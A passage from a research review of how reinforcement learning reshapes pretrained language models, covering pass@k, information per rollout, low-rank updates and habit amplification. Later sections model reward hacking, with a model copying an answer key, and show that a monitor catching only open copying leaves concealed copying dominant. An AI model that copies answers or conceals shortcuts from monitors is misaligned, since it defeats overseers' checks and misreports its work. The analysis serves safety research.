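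Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to help models with problems on which every rollout fails. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find out which it solved often, rarely or not at all. In each round, they briefly fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to ten problems it had solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten it had not solved at all. They then trained it with RL on a wider set of hard problems. After three rounds, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than before training, averaged over five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

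A handful of solutions per round was apparently enough to help RL get past the earlier limit. But those solutions came from outside the model, and Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model can expand what a smaller one solves. The result is therefore evidence that RL combined with imitation can get past the limit, but not that RL alone can.

### Combining skills

RL might also create a new ability by combining skills a model already has. For example, a model may be able to reverse a word and to replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet, but fail to do one after the other. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue that RL can teach a model to combine its existing skills. They used an artificial setting, which lets researchers control what the model has practised.

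*Select and Improve* (2026) reported a more limited result. Its problems were chains of small calculations, with each result feeding into the next. After supervised fine-tuning that included chains of two, RL on chains of three to five taught the model to handle longer ones. After fine-tuning on single calculations only, the same RL brought no improvement, although the model could do every step. Perhaps it never completed a chain during training and so never received a reward to learn from.

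*OMEGA* (2025) trained models on two mathematical skills separately. The models often exceeded 69% accuracy on each skill, but most still failed at problems that required both. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on combined problems. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 69% accuracy on three-part problems after RL on two-part ones, compared with 40% after RL on the original single problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%. These averages don't show whether the models could already solve the three-part problems occasionally.

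The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Training models on separate skills was seldom enough, but training them on combinations helped if they could already solve some of those combinations. If this holds more generally, RL can build longer procedures from shorter ones, as long as earlier training lets the model succeed at least occasionally.

### Eight wrong examples

*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* shows how much RL can depend on form. Its experiments used OLMo-2-1B, a base model that answered 22% of GSM8K problems correctly on the first attempt. All the models then had the same RL on GSM8K, but different fine-tuning beforehand. These scores count a problem as solved if either of two attempts is right:

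| Fine-tuning before RL | Solved after RL |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 60.7% |
| Eight correct sums | 60.9% |
| Eight wrong sums | 69.3% |

One of the wrong examples gives 655 + 115 as 26. Eight such examples can't have taught the model arithmetic. They could only show it where to put its reasoning and its answer, and that was enough to almost double the score after RL. The low score without fine-tuning therefore didn't show that the model lacked the ability to do better.

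The researchers also fine-tuned models on GSM8K solutions into which they had inserted errors. When every solution contained an error, the score before RL fell from 43.6% to 13.8%, but RL then raised it to about 60%. The quality of the reasoning in the examples made almost no difference to the final score.

Wrong sums probably don't teach a model better than correct ones. The eight-point gap between the two sets of eight more likely reflects variation between training runs, and with larger sets correct sums also did better than full solutions. The results fit the superficial alignment hypothesis well for fine-tuning on simple problems. They are weaker evidence for the paper's claim about RL, because the base model already solved more than a fifth of the problems on its first attempt, and RL may only have made that reasoning more reliable.

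### What a rare success shows

Suppose a base model solves a programming problem once in 1,000 attempts. A user with reliable tests can sample programs until one passes, so the model can solve the problem with enough attempts. Without tests, the user has no way to pick the right program out of the 1,000. Whether the model can solve the problem therefore depends on whether the user can test its programs.

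Any cutoff for how many attempts a model can take before a success stops counting as an ability is arbitrary. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts, but they answer that 128 or 1,024 is a realistic number. That distinguishes their base models from a random text generator, though a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts is still not competent at it.

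Failure within a limited number of attempts is also ambiguous. If a model fails n times in a row, the highest success rate consistent with this, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 8,192 attempts at a problem, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 0.037%, or 1 in 2,700. Training can involve far more attempts than a test. A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear about 100 times in a run with a million relevant rollouts, but a test with 256 samples would miss it 97% of the time. The same calculation applies to harmful behaviour, so a developer who samples a model a few thousand times and finds no cheating can't conclude that RL will have none to reinforce.

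Long agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions in sequence, make the comparison even harder. Suppose a task requires 100 correct decisions and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time. Its chance of completing the task is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, and even 256 attempts would succeed less than 1% of the time. If RL raises the accuracy of each decision to 99%, each attempt has a 37% chance of success, and at least one of 256 attempts is almost certain to succeed. Measured by pass@k, the model would appear to have gained a new ability, even though the base model usually got each decision right. Wu and colleagues suggest similarly that some of ProRL's gains may have come from RL making partly reliable steps work together.

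The comparisons above used open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, mostly on questions answered in a single response. Outside researchers can rarely repeat them on frontier models, because companies seldom release the base versions. The 14-billion-parameter models gained and lost fewer problems than most of the smaller ones, but they could already solve nearly all of the mathematics problems before RL, which left little room for gains. Frontier developers can also train for longer, on more kinds of tasks and with more rollouts. ProRL and the work on combined skills suggest that such changes matter, so the crossing curves are much better evidence about the RL recipes that Yue and colleagues tested than about what larger training runs can do.

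## How much information training adds to a pretrained model

A base model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has most, but not all, of what it needs to solve it reliably. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the missing part in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. They look for the shortest computer program that gets a given score from the model, without counting the model's weights toward the program's length. If a few thousand bits are enough, nearly all the information needed for that score must already have been in the model.

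A safety argument based on similar arithmetic has a fairly well-supported premise, but its conclusion doesn't follow. The premise is that RL can add only a little to what a model learned in pretraining, because a pass/fail reward carries very little information, and the conclusion is that the model's aims should stay much as they were.

### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the complexity of a task T at a score δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score:

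C(T, δ) = min { length of P : score of P on T ≥ δ }

The program has to be self-contained. To answer 90% of GSM8K's word problems, it would need a command of English, some knowledge of everyday life and a way to plan a calculation, so it would presumably be very long. A program that can read the weights θ of a language model can leave most of this out. The conditional complexity, C(T, δ | θ), is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score with the weights as an extra input. The difference is the information that the model contains about the task:

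I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that many useful tasks are complex in themselves but need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. The team saw no principled cutoff for "short", so they report the full trade-off between program length and score.

No general method can find the shortest program, but the length of any program that reaches a given score is an upper limit on the complexity for that score. The team therefore built many Python programs and kept the shortest for each score, not counting standard software libraries towards the length. Some programs store training examples, fine-tune the model on them and then answer the test questions. Others store an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights for the model. The rest store a prompt to put before each question.

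The programs use the language model itself to compress stored text. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of 50% takes one bit and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. In a solution to the baker's exercise, the "28" after "48 − 20 =" would take almost no bits, because the model could have predicted it. Measuring in bits makes it possible to compare LIMA's small training set, URIAL's prompt and the retrained output layer.

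A short program shows that little information was missing, but its length doesn't measure how hard that information was to find. For example, a six-digit code for a safe contains about 20 bits, but someone who doesn't know it may need a million tries.

### A few hundred bytes for school mathematics

The team tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and the 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Olmo3. The tasks were GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and following instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in lower case.

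Without adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. In translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, from 22.6 to 34.4.

Most of the 4,358-bit program may be ordinary code. Most of the shortest programs were prompt programs, whose Python script takes 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program was one of them, its compressed prompt took only 654 bits.

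Higher scores required much longer programs. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits, about 275 times as long as the one that scored six points lower. Even the longest programs did not improve much on 78.4%.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training. Their best GSM8K score with the pretrained Olmo3-7B was 67.6%, which took a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. The team concluded that post-training makes abilities from pretraining much easier to reach, which would mean that the weights now contain information a program previously had to supply.

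The drop may have other causes. The team points out that developers included the training data for GSM8K and the instruction test in the post-training of both SmolLM3 and Olmo3, which prepared the models for these tests. The comparison also seems to span a stage between pretraining and post-training, in which SmolLM3 was trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens.

Post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, and no program brought the pretrained version close to 82.8%. A program that stored the entire post-trained model would reach that score, but this doesn't show whether the extra 24 points came from elicitation or from new learning.

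All the program lengths are upper limits, and some are probably far too high. Pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of 3 billion weights stored at 16 bits each. The fine-tuning data came to only about 30 million bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training should in principle do as well at less than a thousandth of the length.

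### Replies to earlier critics

Raghavendra and Lambert objected that performance keeps improving with more post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the information required depends on the target score, and that a very high score on some tasks may require an arbitrarily large amount. For example, a model can need much more information to reach 95% than to reach 72%. This answers the objection by making the hypothesis a matter of degree, so a supporter and a critic could accept the same curve relating information to score and still disagree about whether to call the training superficial.

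They also reply to *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, which counted knowledge as superficial only if a new output layer could recover it. On Olmo3-7B, retraining the output layer gave neither short programs nor high scores. An output layer as large as Llama 2 7B's takes about 2 billion bits to store. A prompt of a few hundred bits can affect every layer of the network, so changing the deeper layers' computations doesn't have to take much information.

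Other research compresses the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per parameter and treats this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little. For SmolLM3, that would still be 3 billion bits, a hundred times the size of the GSM8K training data. The amount of information fine-tuning adds could be much smaller than this compressed size.

The team could measure only the conditional complexity of GSM8K, not the information a model contains about the task, because nobody knows how to estimate the length of the shortest program that solves GSM8K without a language model.

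### At most one bit per rollout

Program length puts a limit on how much information a task needs. For outcome-based RL, there is also a limit on how much information the rewards can supply. If a rollout passes with probability p and the checker reports only pass or fail, the result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

| Success rate | Bits per rollout |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
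| 25% | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 0% | 0 |

At a success rate of 25%, 16 rollouts on the baker's exercise carry about 13 bits in total. If the model always fails, the rollouts carry no information, which matches the earlier result that a group of 16 failures has no effect on training.

The rollouts also contain thousands of tokens, but the model wrote these itself. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that, without the rewards, these tokens contain nothing that would help the model do the task better. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, every token that the model would not have predicted adds information, whether or not it matters for the answer.

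*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025), a study of a fine-tuning method that trains fewer parameters, estimates that RL provides about 1,000 times less information per token than supervised learning when rollouts are thousands of tokens long. In one of its experiments, 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each supplied at most 320,000 bits, or one bit per rollout. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. At one bit each, those 5.3 million rollouts would supply less than a megabyte. DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, which could add up to another bit per rollout.

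If RL supplies so little information, a small change to the weights should be enough to hold it. Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA

At rank 1, the smallest setting, B is a single column and A is a single row. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, training adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Rank-1 LoRA for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, and in RL on mathematics it reached the same accuracy as training all 8 billion. In supervised fine-tuning on large datasets, low-rank adapters did worse than full training, apparently because they ran out of capacity.

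Counting one bit per rollout leaves out the information in the questions. Someone with the base model, the training code, the questions, the random seed and a record of the rewards could replay the run and get the same trained model, so the information in these inputs limits how much training could have added. The questions may well take more bits than the rewards. At 100 bits each, 10,000 word problems take a million bits, about three times the 320,000 for the rewards. The total is still tiny compared with the 128 billion bits that an 8-billion-parameter model takes up at 16 bits per weight.

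### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris and colleagues looked for the smallest change that still works. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the main directions in which each weight matrix acts and combines them using fixed random matrices. Training sets only the numbers that determine how much of each combination to add, and many weight matrices can share the same few numbers. With 13 numbers at 16 bits each, the trained part takes 208 bits.

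They applied RL to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared the results with published ones for training the full model. Scores are percentages, and the average covers six mathematics tests:

| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

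On average, training 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the gain from full training, and training 196 gave 87%. With 13 numbers, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did much worse than RL, reaching 83% on GSM8K compared with 91%. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT has to use its capacity to fit every detail of the example solutions, including irrelevant ones, while the rewards in RL make it possible to separate the relevant details from the rest.

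The headline result, 91% on GSM8K, is weaker evidence than the gains on MATH500 and the AIME, because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. The gain on GSM8K could therefore be 15 points or less than four. The starting model had also already been post-trained, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining.

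Morris and colleagues suggest an explanation close to the superficial alignment hypothesis. The model may already have the knowledge it needs, and training may change only its style, for example by making its answers longer. They tested only mathematics. The 208 bits don't include the code that applies them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count 8,376 bits for the script of a LoRA adapter alone, so the complete program would probably be longer than the one that brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%.

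### Sparse and low-rank changes

These experiments restricted the update in advance, but other researchers let RL train every parameter and then checked which ones had changed. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that only 5 to 30% of parameters changed, across ten models and seven algorithms. Training just those parameters from the start gave almost the same model.

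In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast between RL and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the public models they examined, RL had left 36 to 92% of the weights unchanged, while SFT had left only 0.6 to 18.8% unchanged. But they call this sparsity a "surface artifact", partly because of how computers store the weights. Most RL software uses a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number it can store above 1 is about 1.008, so a weight that should move from 1 to 1.002 stays at 1 and counts as unchanged.

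In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their RL training in a more precise 32-bit format. Performance was identical, and the sparsity disappeared. Zhu and colleagues removed most of the sparsity by increasing the size of the training steps.

They don't think rounding is the whole explanation, because some of the training software's internal calculations were already in 32 bits. RL also tends to make its larger changes in the same places. They took five RL models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms, and compared one layer of them in pairs. Of the weights that changed in either model, 55 to 60% had changed in both, compared with the 37 to 47% expected by chance. This is a moderate pattern, much weaker than RL leaving most of the network unchanged.

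A change to a model's weights can also be simple without being sparse. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) decomposed the weight differences between RL models and their base models into rank-1 components. For each matrix, they kept only the largest component, scaled it up to the size of the whole update and added it to the base model. On average, this gave 99% of the trained model's accuracy. Models trained by SFT needed many more components.

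They describe the result as recovering over 99% of the gain, but their measure divides the model's accuracy by the RL-trained model's accuracy. If RL raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, a model with 99% of the final accuracy would score 79.2%, which is 96% of the gain. That would still be striking for such a simple change.

The rank-1 result can be consistent with *RL's Razor* and the study of small subnetworks, which both found that RL's updates have full or nearly full rank. Full rank means only that the components beyond the largest aren't exactly zero, so they could be small and contribute little to accuracy. A rank-1 update to every matrix in the network still contains millions of numbers, far more than TinyLoRA's 13.

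The size or shape of a weight change is a poor predictor of how much a model's behaviour changes. Shenfeld and colleagues tested how well different measurements predicted forgetting, the loss of old abilities during training on a new task. In a small image-recognition network, measures of weight change explained 34 to 58% of the variation in forgetting, while KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, explained 96%. In their language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

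### Why RL stays close to the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues use "RL's Razor" as a name for the tendency of RL to choose, among all the ways to succeed at a task, one that is close to the original model in KL divergence. Suppose a base model solves the baker's exercise by multiplying first in 20% of its answers, solves it by counting tray by tray in 5%, and gets it wrong in the other 75%. The closest distribution with no wrong answers scales up both correct methods equally, to 80% and 20%. Its KL divergence from the base model is

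0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) = ln 4 = 1.39 nats

SFT on solutions that all count tray by tray could also make the model answer correctly every time. But the model would go from using that method in 5% of its answers to using it in all of them, a KL divergence of ln 20, or 3.00 nats.

For a model with a starting success rate of p, the smallest possible divergence is −log₂ p bits, which is 2 bits at 25% and about 10 bits at 0.1%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, a basic form of RL with pass/fail rewards ends at the solution with this smallest divergence. One condition is that if training can produce two models, it can also produce any mixture of them, which isn't generally true of neural networks.

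Their experiments support the general tendency. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, with no KL penalty. RL improved the new skill and left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while SFT lowered those scores.

In RL, unlike SFT, the model learns from its own answers, and training makes wrong answers less likely. To separate these two effects, the team tested a version of RL that trained only on the model's correct answers, and a method that made wrong answers less likely but used text from other sources. The first behaved like ordinary RL and the second like SFT, so the difference comes from the model learning from its own answers. In the image-recognition network, SFT on labels chosen to minimize KL divergence forgot even less than RL did.

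The team did not test frontier-scale models. They also measured forgetting with tests of abilities such as knowledge, common sense and coding, which would miss most changes in disposition. The solution closest to the base model can also be a bad one. If most of the base model's rewarded answers come from copying an answer key, making all its rewarded answers more likely produces a model that mostly copies.

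### From few bits to the same aims

The information argument for safety is that a small update should leave a model's aims mostly unchanged. Pretraining supplies billions of bits and outcome-based RL at most a few million, so a reasoning model should still have roughly the aims of the human-like characters in its training data.

The main objection is that some bits matter far more than others. Most of what a model learns in pretraining is knowledge of particular things, such as the capital of Mongolia or the syntax of a programming language, and has little to do with the model's goals. A goal may take very few bits to specify. For example, a chess program that picks the move with the highest evaluation plays to win. A one-bit change, from highest to lowest, would make it play to lose while leaving its knowledge of chess intact.

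A language model has no such switch that anyone knows of, but pretraining may make it possible to specify some goals with almost as few bits. If a base model could imitate a thousand characters equally well, picking one would take about 10 bits. Picking a character that it would adopt only once in a million times would take about 20 bits.

The experiments on Llama 2's refusals also suggest that changing a model's dispositions can take little information, since a page of instructions was enough to elicit refusals.

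One reply is that pretraining supplies more than facts. Given a story about someone locked out of their house, a base model will have the character look for the spare key, which already looks like pursuing a goal. RL then starts from human ways of wanting and pursuing things. This makes it plausible that human-like aims survive RL, but the argument rests on what pretraining teaches, and the number of bits RL adds gives it little further support.

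The small-update argument implies that training can't add a large body of new knowledge, or an elaborate system of values unrelated to anything people have written, because neither would fit in a few million bits. A goal such as getting the highest score by any means would easily fit, because it is short to describe in concepts the model already has.

Whether RL instils such a goal depends on which differences in behaviour affect the reward. If an honest model and a ruthless one would earn the same rewards, those rewards can't favour either, and the same is true of LIMA's good examples. If ruthlessness earns more, a small part of the available information could be enough to instil the goal.

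In an RL run of 100,000 rollouts with a 50% success rate, the rewards carry at most 100,000 bits, about 23 times the length of the 4,358-bit program that brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. At a 1% success rate, the limit is about 8,000 bits, still nearly twice the program's length. It therefore seems that even a modest run could supply enough information to change a model's behavior substantially.

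The comparison is only suggestive, because both figures are upper limits. Rewards on similar questions give some of the same information, and some rewards come from lucky answers, so the useful information could be far below 100,000 bits. The shortest program could be well under 4,358 bits. The researchers could also try many programs and keep the best, whereas RL has to reach its result through small changes to the weights. Finally, the program raises a score on school mathematics, which tests an ability rather than a goal.

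The same method could measure dispositions, since its definition of a task allows any way of scoring an answer. A researcher could compare the shortest program that makes a base model copy from an available answer key 90% of the time with the shortest one that makes it solve the problem itself. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a related way to assess dangerous abilities, reasoning that if a model's weights hardly shorten the program needed for a harmful task, releasing them does little to make that task easier.

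## How reinforcement learning makes one pretrained habit dominant

If a model already takes a shortcut once in a thousand responses, reinforcement learning only has to make the shortcut more common. When training also penalizes drift from the starting model, a formula gives the share of responses that would use the shortcut at the best balance between reward and drift. According to the formula, a rare habit can end up in almost every response. Experiments on output formats and ways of solving mathematics problems show part of this effect in real models.

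### Balancing reward against drift

With a KL penalty, training tries to maximize expected reward − β × KL. For a single prompt, let p(y) be the starting model's probability of writing the complete response y, q(y) the trained model's, and r(y) the reward. The objective is then

Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln(q(y) / p(y))

Adding a little probability to response y changes this total at a rate of r(y) − β ln(q(y) / p(y)) − β. At the optimum, moving probability from one response to another can't raise the total, so this rate must be the same for every response. Solving for q(y) gives

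q(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert derives the same formula in his lecture on regularization. If all the responses that use a shortcut earn the same amount more than all the others, it becomes

new odds = old odds × exp(reward advantage / β)

Suppose the answer key to the baker's exercise is available, and the model copies from it in 1 of 1,000 responses. Copying earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. At β = 0.2, the multiplier is exp(5), or about 148, so the odds of copying rise from 1:999 to 148:999, which is about 13% of responses. Halving β squares the multiplier and raises the share to 96%. The last column of this table shows the same calculation for a shortcut that starts at one in a million responses.

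| β | Multiplier | Share if it starts at 1 in 1,000 | Share if it starts at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

Copying every time would add at least ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, of KL divergence per response. The length of the response makes no difference, because only the decision to copy has changed. By comparison, the 38 separate choices in the earlier example added up to about 44 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty for copying every time is 0.69, which is less than the reward gain of almost 1. At β = 0.2, the penalty is 1.38, which exceeds the gain, and the optimal policy copies only 13% of the time.

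Developers of reasoning models often use much weaker penalties. R1-Zero's β was 0.001, which would make the penalty for universal copying only 0.007. Lambert's lecture lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained without a KL penalty. In his group's work on agents that use a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe had none. With β at zero, the formula puts all the probability on the responses with the highest reward, and how far a habit spreads depends on how long training lasts and what the model happens to sample.

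### When a shortcut can spread

The formula weighs every possible response, including those the model never writes during training. In practice, a behaviour has to appear in a rollout before it can earn anything. If it occurs once in a million responses, the chance that it appears at all in 100,000 rollouts is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 10%

A behaviour that appears in one in a million responses would appear around five times in R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts. Training reinforces a success more strongly when it is rare. If one of 16 rollouts passes, its advantage is +3.87, compared with +1.73 when four pass. But one update can usually multiply a token's probability by no more than about 1.2. At that limit, a behaviour that depends on one token would need about 38 updates to go from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the model would normally have to produce it again before each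 update. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable reward checkers, similarly notes that a model can't exploit a faulty checker if it is too weak to produce the response the checker wrongly rewards.

To become dominant, the shortcut must also earn more reward than the alternatives. The example assumed that every other response failed, but honest solutions often pass, and the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor as those of copied ones. If the model works out the baker's exercise correctly in 60% of responses and copies in 0.1%, then after training at a low β nearly all its responses will be correct, but only about 0.17% will be copied. If it works out the exercise correctly in only 1% of responses and still copies in 0.1%, about 9% will be copied after training.

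These figures assume that training can make each correct honest solution more likely and each incorrect one less likely. Training may instead be unable to make honest work more reliable, but still able to change how often the model copies. The result then depends on the average reward of each method. If copying always passes and honest work passes 60% of the time, copying's average reward is 0.4 higher, and at β = 0.05 its share of answers rises from 0.1% to 75%. A shortcut is therefore most likely to become dominant on tasks where honest work often fails and training does little to improve it.

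A penalty can stop copying from spreading, depending on which responses it catches. Suppose a monitor catches a random quarter of copied answers and deducts 2 from the reward each time. The average reward for copying falls from 1 to 0.5, and at β = 0.1 its final share drops from 96% to 13%. If the monitor instead always catches the quarter of copied answers that mention the key and never catches the rest, training removes the open copying, but the concealed copying keeps its full advantage and rises to 94% of all responses.

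### Pretraining on known mixtures

Studying this selection in models such as Qwen is difficult because their developers don't publish the pretraining data. For *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) therefore pretrained models from scratch, at 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on mathematical documents and up to three collections of exercises with solutions. TinyGSM's solutions are Python programs written by GPT-3.5. OpenMathInstruct1's solutions also use code, but another model wrote them in a recognizably different layout. OpenMathInstruct2's solutions are in ordinary language. The base models could write in every format in their training data.

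The team then applied RL to GSM8K's word problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, whatever the format. Most runs used PPO, an older algorithm than the one DeepSeek used for R1. The models quickly settled on a single format, and the 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three collections did so within its first pass through the problems. Its accuracy also rose fastest during that pass.

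| Model size and exercise collections | Formats before RL | Format after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million, all three | Mixed | TinyGSM |
| 150 million, TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | 62% OpenMathInstruct1, 28% TinyGSM | TinyGSM |
| 150 million, TinyGSM and eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | Similar to the row above | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 1 billion, all three | Mixed, with ordinary language least common | Ordinary language |

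A format can therefore become dominant even if it starts in the minority. In most runs, the format with the highest accuracy before RL became dominant, as when TinyGSM overtook a format more than twice as common. But in the last two cases, TinyGSM was also more accurate at the start, and another format still took over. The larger model did better after switching to ordinary language, probably because it had more capacity to learn to answer correctly that way. The model trained on eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1 did worse than the one trained on four, and its accuracy declined further towards the end of training. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues call this a failure of RL.

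The formula helps explain why a model can end up using one format almost exclusively. If the model can choose its format but can't yet make its answers in either format more reliable, each format's average accuracy acts as its reward. The team normally used β = 0.001, at which an accuracy advantage of one percentage point multiplies a format's odds by exp(0.01 / 0.001), or about 22,000. The formula is less useful for predicting which format will dominate, because accuracy changes during training and a format can become dominant before the model has learned to use a better one.

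With the penalty β raised to 0.01, a model that had switched to TinyGSM under a smaller penalty still gave some answers in ordinary language. Its accuracy with one attempt was about the same, and its chance of solving a problem within 64 attempts stayed stable instead of falling slightly. GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1, also made models converge on one format, but less smoothly. Repeatedly fine-tuning the base model on its own correct answers shifted it only mildly towards one format.

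RL also improved accuracy in a model pretrained only on TinyGSM, which had no other format to choose, so RL did more than select a format. This model began to follow TinyGSM's conventions more closely, even settling on one kind of quotation mark for the comment that opens each program. The quotation marks don't affect the answer, but RL reinforces every token in a correct rollout.

The billion-parameter models also improved on MATH-500, a set of harder problems that they had not trained on during RL. The model pretrained on all three collections rose from 33.4% to 43.8%, but its pretraining data included similar synthetic problems. The model pretrained only on TinyGSM rose from 4.8% to 9.6%. RL seems to have made existing mathematical skills more reliable, as well as determining the form in which the model used them.

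### Random and wrong rewards

In *Echo Chamber*, the reward at least depended on whether the answer was right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained models with rewards that didn't, or that depended on it in the wrong direction. They used GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which got 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. These were its gains:

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
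|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the starting model's 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

To test wrong answers, the researchers chose problems on which the starting model's most common answer was incorrect, and rewarded the model for giving that answer. These rewards may have improved the model because, unlike random ones, they still provide some guidance. To reach a plausible wrong answer, a model has to read the question, do most of the reasoning and state a result, and training reinforces these steps too.

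The team traced much of the improvement to a habit they call code reasoning. In 65% of its answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code and then predicted the output, though it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of these answers right and 28.0% of those without code. (A table in the same paper gives the second figure as 35.0%, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) The share of answers with code rose to about 90% or more with every uninformative reward, reaching 95.6% with random rewards.

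If neither the accuracy of answers with code nor that of answers without it had changed, increasing the share of answers with code from 65% to 95.6% would have raised the score by 10 points, to about 59%. The actual gain from random rewards was about twice as large. Shao and colleagues suggest that training also strengthened other useful habits, such as not repeating the same text.

They tested the explanation by encouraging code directly. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. In another run, they rewarded only answers that contained the word "python". Within 20 steps, more than 99% of the Qwen model's answers contained code, and its score rose by at least as much as it had with the prompt. When they required answers to avoid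 Python, rewarding the format no longer helped but rewarding wrong answers still did, so code can't be the only habit involved.

Llama and OLMo 2 models, by contrast, mostly stayed level or got worse with random and wrong rewards. Some never wrote code. One OLMo 2 model wrote code in 98% of its answers but did better without it, so strengthening the habit would have lowered its score. Even Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model, was more accurate without code, and useful rewards made it write less code. Whether a dominant habit raises a model's score depends on how well that model can use it.

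### How a coin toss can favour a habit

On average, random rewards raise the probability of each response as often as they lower it. The first version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism open, but the revised abstract from February 2026 attributes the effect to clipping, the usual limit on each update.

The limit affects common and rare tokens differently. Suppose the algorithm stops pushing once a token's probability has risen or fallen by 20%. A token at 1% can rise to 1.2% or fall to 0.8%. A token at 90% can fall to 72%, but its upper limit would be 108%, which it can never reach. The limit therefore stops downward pushes on common tokens but never upward ones. Over many updates, the tokens the model already prefers can become more likely even though the rewards carry no information.

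When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, 650 steps of training on random rewards did not reproduce the improvement. But further runs without clipping varied a lot, and in some the model improved by chance. Chen et al. (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping makes a model more confident in what it already tends to write, but find that greater confidence isn't enough to improve its answers. *Checking the Checkers* cites other research that considers the clipping bias too small to act as a training signal. The paper lists clipping, memorized test problems and the strength of the starting model as competing explanations, and describes the question as unsettled.

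### Memorized answers

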